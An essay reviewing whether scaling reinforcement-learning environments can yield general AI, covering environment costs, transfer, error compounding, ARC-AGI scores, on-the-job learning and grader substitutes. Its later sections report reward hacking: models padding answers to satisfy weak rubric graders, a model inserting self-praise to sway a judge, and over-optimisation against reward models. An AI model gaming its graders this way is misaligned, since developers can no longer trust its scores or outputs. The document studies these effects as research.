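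The Apple results also suggest that larger models gain less from breadth. With 32,768 tasks, the group compared a narrow set in 32 apps with a broader one in 64 apps, which also had more varied starting data and more distractions. On AppWorld, a separate test of using apps, models trained on the broader set scored higher than those trained on the narrow one, by 6.6 points at 4 billion parameters, 3.2 at 9 billion and 0.3 at 27 billion. On another test, the largest model did slightly worse after training on either set than before, and improved only in a run with far more training.

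Each new environment also tends to help less as more are added. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, and the gains became smaller after 500. About half of the improvement came from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar slowdown between 50 and 85 environments.

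Diminishing returns do not refute Amodei's claim, because pre-training has them too and GPT-2 still developed new abilities. But these experiments mostly test whether practice in some apps, puzzles or codebases helps with others of a similar kind. Amodei's claim is about transfer between much less similar tasks, such as from programming to planning a conference, and the curves may not hold there. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no such law holds for arbitrary environments, and He and colleagues claim only the order of their exponents, not the values. The experiments are good evidence for spending money on new environments before new tasks, but much weaker evidence that a few thousand environments will be enough.

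### What the environments cost

The company Mechanize builds environments and sells them to leading AI laboratories. Each environment simulates a piece of real work, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug, and grades the result. One engineer usually makes a task from start to finish, and others review it. According to Mechanize, the engineer has to anticipate how a model will interpret the instructions, what it will overlook in the code, and where it will take shortcuts that a careful person would not.

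Drawing on experience of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, Auriel W warns in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that a broken environment makes the model worse.

A rough calculation shows what full coverage might cost. Assume 20,000 tasks, which is close to the number in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Assume that one engineer needs a week to build an environment for each, which fits the 40-odd hours that each FrontierCode task took. With 50 working weeks in a year, the total is

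20,000 × 1 / 50 = 400 engineer-years.

This work would take 400 engineer-years and cost $120 million, assuming $300,000 per engineer-year. Mechanize's staff of about 35 would need more than 11 years to finish it, even if they all did nothing else.

One environment per task is probably too few, given how much variety helped in the experiments. Preparing accounts for a bakery, for example, differs from preparing them for a hospital. With 100 environments per task, the total rises to 40,000 engineer-years and $12 billion. The biggest technology companies could afford that, but finding enough people who understand both the work and the models might be harder. Some of the 20,000 tasks are physical, so covering only intellectual work would cost less.

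Transfer reduces the coverage a developer needs, but by less than one might expect. By the formula in the first section, getting 90% of the possible gain requires coverage of (0.9 − r) / (1 − r), where r is the transfer ratio.

| Transfer ratio | Tasks to train directly | Engineer-years, 1 environment per task | Engineer-years, 100 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 | 360 | 36,000 |
| 0.1 | 17,800 | 356 | 35,600 |
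| 0.6 | 15,000 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 200 | 20,000 |

Even a ratio of 0.6 saves only a sixth of the work for a developer who wants 90% of the gain, because few tasks can be left at 60%. A developer who wants only half the gain would need no further coverage at that ratio. Transfer might save more by reducing the number of environments each task needs. If a model that already knows a hundred office programs can learn the next one from 10 environments instead of 100, the cost of training it on that program falls by 90%.

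Building environments automatically could save far more than either. He et al. put the cost of one method at about $4.10 per environment and of another at $0.18 per task. At $4.10 each, two million environments would cost about $8 million instead of $12 billion. But artificial environments are not full substitutes for real ones. When He et al. mixed about 9.4 artificial environments with each real one, the success rate was 5% below the all-real level. If the same proportion held for two million environments, people would still have to build about 190,000 real ones, or 3,800 engineer-years of work at a week each. The experiment used small models and at most a few hundred environments, so it supports only the rough conclusion that a mixture could cut the labour about tenfold.

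Practice in the environments also costs money. In one online estimate, a developer uses a task five times and the model makes 64 attempts each time, or 320 in total. At $0.10 to $1 per attempt, these cost $32 to $320. If each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, they cost $2,400. The computing may therefore cost hundreds of times as much as a $4 environment, and a cheap environment with a bad grader wastes all of that money.

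### Any skill, but not every skill

Some people see the need for so many environments as a sign that something is missing. One commenter on LessWrong compared the effort to the expert systems of the 1980s, when companies paid specialists to write their knowledge out as rules, and doubted that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence. Another replied that it may not have to. They argued that a company could automate most jobs within about a decade by repeatedly finding a valuable skill its models lack, building environments for it and adding them to the next training run, even if its models learn far less efficiently than people do. They thought that models might need less and less practice for each new task after enough varied training, but also wanted to know what it would cost to train models for every major job as intensively as they have been trained for mathematics and programming.

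In a separate exchange on the forum, a sceptic of rapid self-improvement expected AI to improve over the next few years mainly through deliberate training on particular skills. Leading models could then get good at any particular skill, but not at all of them, because each takes effort and computing power.

The reply was that automating the building of environments might alone be enough. An AI learning a subject resembles a student with a textbook, who notices puzzles before being able to solve them. Choosing a puzzle and saying what would count as a solution takes less expertise than solving it. By turning the puzzles into graded tasks and practising them, the AI learns more of the subject and can pose harder ones. On this view, the process could go on indefinitely, and building environments, though tedious, is itself a general skill.

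The sceptic doubted that training a model is a single skill. Knowing how to keep a training run stable carries over from one subject to another, but noticing that a model has learned a trick that works in the simulation and would fail in a real hospital requires knowledge of hospitals. The sceptic was most unsure whether an AI can build a curriculum for a subject in which neither it nor its developers have much experience.

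Recent experiments support parts of both positions. In 2025 Zeng and colleagues tried to get leading language models to build environments, but the models struggled to write unambiguous instructions and reliable graders, so the researchers built all 400 environments themselves. By October 2026, Szot and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro generate 64 apps with more than 10,000 functions and 458,752 tasks. A program kept a task only if its grader rejected the starting state and accepted the result of a reference solution. This filter catches impossible tasks and graders that pass a model for doing nothing, but it would miss a grader that also accepts wrong solutions, which is the more dangerous fault in reinforcement learning.

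*Agent-World* describes a process close to textbook recursive self-improvement. After each round of training, an AI system tests the model, finds where it fails, writes new tasks aimed at those weaknesses and trains it again. On a database test, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 29.5% to 36.3% in the first round and to 38.1% in the second, a gain only about a quarter as large. A larger, 120-billion-parameter model diagnosed the failures and wrote the tasks, so the experiment does not show that a model can build its own curriculum.

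Aiming tasks at a model's weaknesses seems worthwhile. *EnvHarness* (2026) compared environments fitted to the model's current level with the same number of ordinary ones. It used each set to write a bank of advice the model could consult. All four models tested had higher success rates with advice from the fitted environments than with advice from the ordinary ones, by 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points.

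The sceptic eventually accepted that the reply was plausible, but predicted that computing power would become the bottleneck, especially if AI continues to need far more practice than people do. Teaching the first AI a skill would also take much more computing than running that AI afterwards, so a later AI might delegate the work to a specialist instead of learning the skill itself. Capabilities would still grow explosively, but across many AI systems instead of within one. That would satisfy the coverage reading of premise 3 if the specialists can work together.

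### How far more computing goes

Ord expects computing to become a serious constraint, for a different reason from the information argument in the previous section. A developer can spend more computing on reinforcement learning or on inference, the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to estimate that matching the benefit of 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In general, matching a k-fold increase in inference takes about a k²-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

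A blog version, *How well does RL scale*, extends the comparison to pre-training. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Other researchers estimate that matching one such step would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. By Ord's rule, it would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Companies could afford large increases at first because they started from very little, but Ord thinks further ones will soon be impractical. Most later gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

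Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. An ability that is too expensive to use widely this year may therefore soon be cheap.

A commenter on Ord's post proposed a test. xAI probably gave Grok 4 about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning as some earlier version. If Ord is right, the earlier version should do as well as Grok 4 when it has 100 times as much computing for each answer. The commenter evidently doubted that it would. It might not, because by Ord's own argument one of the main things reinforcement learning teaches a model is how to make good use of a longer answer. In that case the two kinds of computing are not interchangeable, and Ord's ratio between them holds only for models that have already had a good deal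 of reinforcement learning.

Another commenter thought the inefficiency was an engineering problem, and that companies have every incentive to invent a better method instead of running the present one a million times longer. Ord replied to such objections that the claim is limited. Growth in computing has driven much of AI's progress, and Ord argues only that this source will weaken. Ord does not rule out that recursive self-improvement or something else will make up for it.

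Ord's estimate also leaves out what the model practises. Zeng and colleagues started with a small model that had stopped improving after 20,000 hours of processor time on a collection of 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 hours on the same collection raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 0.49 points, while about 1,100 hours on the 400 new environments raised it by 3.37 points. At least for that model, much of the poor return came from running out of useful things to practise, and the remedy was to build more environments.

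## The gaps between trained tasks

Even if a developer finds a grader for every task on the list, pays for the environments and keeps the model from losing old skills, the result is still a collection of skills. A common objection is that this is not general intelligence, because so much real work isn't covered by any of those skills. An accountant who can fill in any form also has to manage a six-month audit, recognise when an odd invoice should go to the lawyers, apply a tax rule that took effect last week, and learn how a particular client files its receipts.

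An AI could manage some of these and not others. The audit requires combining skills over a long project, and the invoice requires recognising which skill to use. The tax rule is an unfamiliar task, and the client's filing habits have to be learned on the job.

### Joining skills into long projects

If a project has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins everything, the project succeeds with probability pⁿ.

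| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step tenfold lets a model take on projects ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score, but it takes a model from usually failing at a 100-step project to usually finishing it.

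The AI researcher Yann LeCun has applied the same formula to single tokens to argue that a language model's answers go wrong as they get longer. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, repeats the argument. If any wrong token made the final answer wrong, a model writing 12,000 tokens would need an error rate below 0.006% per token to be right half the time. But reasoning models often write that much, abandon several false starts and still reach the right answer, so most of their errors must be recoverable.

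The formula overstates the problem whenever a model can notice a mistake and redo the step. If it catches a share d of its failed steps and tries those again, the chance that a step ends up right rises from p to

p / (1 − (1 − p)d).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and catches and fixes half its mistakes, completes a 100-step task about 60% of the time. If it fixes nine in ten, it succeeds about 90% of the time, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes in the first place. Programming suits this kind of recovery because a failed test reveals the error and the model can undo the change, whereas an email sent to the wrong customer is harder to take back.

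Models also fail to recover from a mistake when whatever caused it keeps them from noticing it. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive visual puzzles like those that websites use to tell people from programs. In one case, a model straightened a crooked photo, checked the result, judged it level and submitted it 3° off. Even when the models could see the results of their actions, misreading the picture caused 85 of their 129 failures.

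The pieces of a project also have to fit together. Zhao and colleagues found that their coding agents passed nearly every test of a single feature but did worse when the features had to work together. Multiplying the success rates of the separate features would not have predicted these failures.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how close leading models come to perfect reliability on simple steps. Its 544 questions are easy for most people and come in families of four close variants. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They can evidently do the tasks, since they scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently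 across repeated tries and variants.

Models would probably do better on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five slightly older models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The questions also don't let a model check the result of an action, so the scores don't measure how well it recovers from mistakes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Together with the crooked photo, this suggests that long projects done entirely in text are considerably closer to working than those that depend on reading a screen.

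### Noticing which skill a situation calls for

A model normally gets a description of its task in training, but often doesn't in real work. A habit it learned on one task can also carry over to another and do harm there, as the grid-world habit did in Xi and colleagues' online shopping task.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a familiar example in November 2025, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the fix introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, the model apologises and brings back the first bug, and the two can alternate indefinitely. The model has been trained intensively to fix bugs, but it fails to detect that it is repeating itself and needs a different approach.

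Sutskever offered two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or developers may take their ideas for new environments from the benchmarks they want to do well on, so that scores rise faster than usefulness. If the second explanation is right, developers have been extending training to the wrong tasks, and choosing different environments could help. However, the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the models he described are now a year old.

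Developers can also train a model directly to notice which kind of problem it faces. An environment could present a customer's complaint without saying whether it calls for a refund, a software fix or a lawyer, and a grader could check the model's choice. This works for confusions that someone has anticipated.

### Unfamiliar tasks

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" rather than as skill itself. He meant how well a system turns experience into skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start and how different the new tasks are. By this definition, a chess program that needed a billion games to reach a certain level is less intelligent than a person who reached it in a thousand, although they play equally well. A developer who can pay for enough practice can train a system to almost any level of skill, so on this view a high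 score may reflect the developer's budget more than the system's intelligence.

Sutskever makes the same distinction with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like a more extreme version of the first student, and that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". People also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Sutskever takes this as a sign that human brains have a better way of learning, which a machine could in principle have too.

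The analogy has held up less well than the definition. Nobody would have expected the first student to settle dozens of open problems in mathematics, as AI systems did in 2026. But those systems were already familiar with mathematics, and a fair test needs tasks that are new to them.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to provide such tasks. In ARC-AGI-2, the second version, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to another grid. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden puzzles (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

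ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and is closer to ordinary work. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of turn-based games that players have to explore without instructions, working out even the goal. Humans can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, for comparison, the organisers paid members of the public to play, giving them one attempt at each game.

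The best models can too, under some conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from September. The model got 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game), which lets it keep any notes it writes, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and it wrote out each game's rules in its own shorthand. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and 100% under the two conditions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

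The second harness supplies no knowledge of the games. It lets the model remember its own earlier thoughts, as a human player would. I therefore think Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) is mostly wrong to treat the difference as a reason to discount the higher score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model facing an unfamiliar task evidently needs a good memory of what it has just tried.

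A better reason for caution is that developers know what an ARC game looks like. They can build thousands of similar games and train models on them, and the published scores don't show whether they did. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A model that small can have very little general knowledge, so practice on one kind of puzzle must help a fair amount. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes in the game but not earlier practice, which Chollet's definition would include. The results are strong evidence that models can now learn small, well-defined environments quickly, but weaker evidence that models could learn an unfamiliar tax rule. The results also don't show that models learn efficiently in Chollet's sense.

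### Whether people are general either

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the standard this objection assumes, because in their view human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program, and people can't find their way by echoes as bats do. People think their intelligence is general because they don't notice the tasks they can't do.

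Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's position, but they refuse to call this intelligence general and see no reason to measure it against human performance.

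This only partly helps the defenders of trained skills. It weakens the complaint that a collection of skills can't be general intelligence, since people have only a collection too. But Goldfeder and colleagues also think that ticking off skills one by one is hopeless, because the list has no end, and they criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI for requiring an ever-growing set of tests. They admire people's ability to specialise quickly, which is supposed to be unnecessary on the coverage reading.

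Their case against a single system that does everything is also weaker than they suggest. It rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. Most of those problems have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. Useful tasks share much of their structure, so one system may well be good at many of them.

### Learning on the job

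Patel framed this last gap as a dilemma in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point building skills such as using Excel into them, because they could learn those skills as needed. If they won't, general intelligence is not near, because every job is full of small tasks that nobody can build in.

Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because it isn't worth building a separate training process for the way each laboratory prepares its slides and for every other small task. A new employee learns such things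 from a short explanation and a few corrections.

One reply is that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

A bigger problem for the dilemma is that skills built in today can earn money before on-the-job learning arrives. By the previous section's estimate, 100 environments for each of 20,000 tasks would cost roughly $12 billion. Patel says that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If AI did 0.1% of $10 trillion worth of that work each year, the value would exceed $12 billion in a little over a year, before computing costs. A laboratory could therefore sensibly buy environments now even if it expected its models to learn on the job within three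 years. This makes the laboratories' spending weak evidence for Patel's view that they expect models to keep generalising poorly.

Some defenders of rapid progress explain the spending by pointing to the route Ruthenis described, in which a narrow automated AI researcher works out how to learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Patel also points out that laboratories are training models in a consultant's PowerPoint skills, which an AI researcher doesn't need.

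The other half of the dilemma assumes that a model without human-like learning can't do most jobs. In a 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers a way round this. A model can already learn within a session from its context, the text it can refer to while working. Patel notes that people often say a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a context could hold those six months of experience, the model might never need to change its adjustable numbers.

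The obstacle is memory. By Patel's figures, an older open model, Llama 3 70B, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, and an hour of video takes about a million tokens. Watching a screen for one job, 40 hours a week for six months, would take about a billion tokens and more than 300 terabytes. Newer designs need much less, and Patel doesn't think memory design is the main bottleneck. But Patel also quotes Amodei's remark that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they were trained on, and tentatively takes this as a sign that practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones. Later sessions also lose whatever a model learns in its context unless something moves it into the model itself.

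The most developed proposal for moving what a model learns in a session into its weights is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model can be run with or without the session in its context. Training adjusts the version without the session so that, on its own attempts at the task, it predicts what the version with the session would have predicted. This requires no grader and gives a training signal on every token instead of one score per attempt. It also passes on what the model learned from the session without making it memorise the transcript. However, if the model learned the wrong lesson, training passes that on too.

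More speculatively, Patel suggests that a model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there overnight. Patel compares this to EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, though an office is much harder to simulate. EfficientZero plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one, so it can probably beat a human novice after both have had two hours with an unfamiliar game.

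Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and absorb what it learned if the verdict is good. Practice on graded tasks makes this possible by producing an agent competent enough to be worth employing. This removes the first half of the dilemma, because built-in skills are not pointless if a model needs them to be given work it can learn from.

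Sutskever expects something similar. People know far less than a language model and rely on learning as they go, so he pictures a newly released superintelligence as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who could become a programmer or a doctor but hasn't yet. Such a system would not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI on its first day, though it might fairly soon.

### Training the gaps, or handing work across them

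A more general reply to the objection is that every gap is itself a task, so a model can practise it. Environments can last for days. They can leave out the instructions or change the rules every time, as the ARC games do. A developer could also set a series of jobs at one simulated company, where what the model finds out in the first job helps it with the tenth. All of these can have automatic graders. Patel says the laboratories are mainly betting that millions of such tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving habits, much as broad text did in Amodei's comparison with GPT-2.

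Training on long tasks is slow, however, because a week-long project can take a week of work to produce one score. A value function would help by estimating, partway through a task, how well it is going, much as a chess player senses that losing a piece was a mistake whatever happens later. Sutskever thinks a value function would speed up training but wouldn't enable anything that was impossible without it.

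Skill at crossing gaps also has to carry over from simulated companies to real ones. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are encouraging on this point, but Xi and colleagues measured only weak transfer between environments, although their models were far smaller.

A different answer is that no single system has to cross the gaps. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a limited kind of task and use one another's services. One of the services is to develop new services, so the collection can extend itself to any task without any part being a general agent. Goldfeder and colleagues also want to combine specialists into larger systems, with engineers designing the coordination. This approach is compatible with the view of the sceptic in the previous section who expected AI to be good at any one skill but not all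 of them.

A coordinator still has to divide up the project and decide which specialist to call, so it takes on the problems of joining and noticing. That may be progress, since a developer can concentrate on training one coordinator well. Specialists can also check each other's work. Suppose again that a worker gets 99% of steps right, and that a checker catches nine in ten of the mistakes. A 100-step task then succeeds 90% of the time. If the checker shares half of the worker's blind spots and catches only 45% of the mistakes, the success rate falls to 58%. In *TuringSpace*, misjudging depth was the leading cause of failure for every model, so a second model may miss many of the first one's mistakes in visual work.

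Drexler's model handles the macrophage task by training a new service for it. Patel objected that this costs too much for such a small task, but automatic methods of building environments are lowering the cost. These methods can't produce more of the laboratory's own slides, so if the biologist has labelled only a few dozen, the new service will have to learn from those.

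## Tasks without an automatic grader

Training a model to cross the gaps between tasks still requires graders, and critics object that taste, strategy, writing and ethics have no score to train against. Twieg made this point about George R. R. Martin's novel *The Winds of Winter*. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open-ended work, such as advice, explanations and creative writing, makes up 56.4% of language-model use.

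Developers train models on these tasks anyway, using substitutes for a true check. The closest substitute is to split the work into parts that a program or a model can check. Comparison with a reference answer is the next closest, followed by rubrics, reward models and, last, a model's judgement of its own work.

### Checkable parts and reference answers

Many of the claims in a business report can be checked, even though nobody can write a test for whether the whole report is good. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that has to state a company's revenue for 2025. A model makes three attempts. Two take 100 million from a draft of the accounts, one takes 120 million from the final version, and all three give the amount in dollars. It is easy to check the version history, which shows that 120 million is right, and the source file, which shows that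 the currency should be euros.

A checker can use disagreement between attempts to decide where to look. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 made ten attempts at each of several hundred tasks in banking, law and consulting. Where the attempts disagreed about a claim, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Where all ten agreed, they were still wrong 34% of the time, and a vote can't catch those errors.

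Checking the parts of a piece of work can also miss faults in the whole, as the feature-by-feature tests did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. For example, every factual claim in a strategy memo can be true even though its recommendation is wrong.

If someone has already written a good answer, a model can compare new attempts with it. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), from Tencent, describes training models to decide whether an answer in mathematics, logic or science means the same as the reference answer. This works well when a question has one right answer that can be worded in many ways, but less well for legal arguments. A good argument may look nothing like the reference, and one that improves on the reference may not score any higher.

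A model can exploit a judge even when the judge has a reference answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict what a computer system will show next, with a judge comparing each prediction to the true output. The model could still raise its score by inserting praise of its own prediction. The developers therefore based part of the score on a fixed rule, which praise can't influence.

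### Rubrics

A rubric is a written checklist that a model applies to an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of thousands of medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer as a guide. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, with 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. A second model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

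(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria).

Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has three criteria: advise calling an ambulance (1.0), ask about other symptoms (0.7) and mention possible causes (0.3). An answer that advises calling an ambulance and lists causes, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10 instead of adding up weights.

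Gunjal and colleagues compared this version with other substitutes by training a small model on about 3,500 health questions. They tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that comes with rubrics written by doctors.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without RL | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
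| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge something specific to look for evidently helps a lot, and a rubric does this about as well as a reference answer, even when the rubric's writer has no reference answer. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it favours models trained with them. A multiple-choice science test with an answer key provides better evidence. On that test, models trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the judge's mark alone.

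Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether higher checklist scores reflected better answers. They trained a small model with either a weak or a strong grader, then had a panel of three leading models from different companies regrade its answers. With the weak grader, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. Of the medical criteria that the weak grader had just started to mark as met, all three panel models rejected 39% early in training and 65% later. Often a criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one. With the strong grader, all three rejected between 15% and 21% throughout.

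But a strong grader can't make up for a poor rubric. The panel preferred the strong-grader model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

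The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be padded, misleading or false. HealthBench also puts most of its weight (76%) on inclusion, so some of the gains in the table above may come from answers that cover more. The panel also consists of models and may undervalue thoroughness, but that would not easily explain a drop in factual correctness.

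Several groups have proposed fixes. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faults in the rubric before training, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the list keeps changing. Better instructions to the judge can also expose the problem. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the average score for a set of answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42 once the judge was told not to credit an answer merely for claiming to be correct.

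### Reward models and over-optimisation

With a reward model, nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the reward model's scores to predict their choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance is 73%. Practice against a reward model can help well beyond conversation, as it did with mathematics in the experiment by Yin and colleagues.

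Karpathy's warning about training too long against a reward model describes over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Early in training, the model can usually raise its score easily by writing better answers. Once those easy improvements run out, it gains more from other features that tend to correlate with people's choices, such as length or a confident tone.

An early measurement of this comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model against the smaller ones and tracked what the gold model thought of the results. The gold score rose,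 peaked and fell, roughly following

R = d (α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far training has moved the model's output from where it began. The constants α and β describe how fast quality improves and how strongly exploitation lowers it. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and disappears when d reaches 7.4. Under this formula, the gain always peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it disappears.

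Larger reward models and more comparisons gave a higher peak. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not raise the peak and had much the same effect as stopping early. The experiment used models from the GPT-3 era and no human judges, but later studies have found the same rise and fall. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

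A developer can therefore benefit from an imperfect score by stopping training in time. The training score doesn't show when to stop, so the developer needs a better measure, such as expert grades on a small sample. That measure also has to stay accurate on new material. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers tuned until it agreed with people 80% of the time on 15 software projects, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

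### A model as its own judge

The easiest substitute is to have the model judge its own answers. This can work if there is a generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this gap as the average quality of the answers a model keeps after checking its own work, minus the average quality of all its answers.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and when it checks its answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 24 percentage points over its original accuracy. Training the model to write more answers like the ones it kept moves its accuracy towards 64%, without anyone telling it which answers were right. This works because the model can already recognise many of its mistakes, and training teaches it to make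 fewer of them.

But the mistakes that remain are mostly ones the model can't recognise. Suppose that after training, 36% of its answers are still wrong, and it accepts 80% of its wrong answers and 80% of its right ones. The answers it keeps are then no more accurate than its answers overall, so the gap is zero and improvement stops.

A model can improve just by thinking only while it corrects more errors than it introduces. This becomes harder to sustain because the errors left after each round are the hardest for it to detect. Optimists sometimes argue that people get smarter this way and that an AI could do so indefinitely, but people also get new evidence from the world while they think.

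Song and colleagues found that on school maths problems the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point from the start, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Small sudoku puzzles are easy to check in principle, but only the largest models had a gap on them. So even when a task is easier to check than to do, the model still has to be good at checking it. These models are two years old, and today's can check much more, but better checking only delays the closing of the gap.

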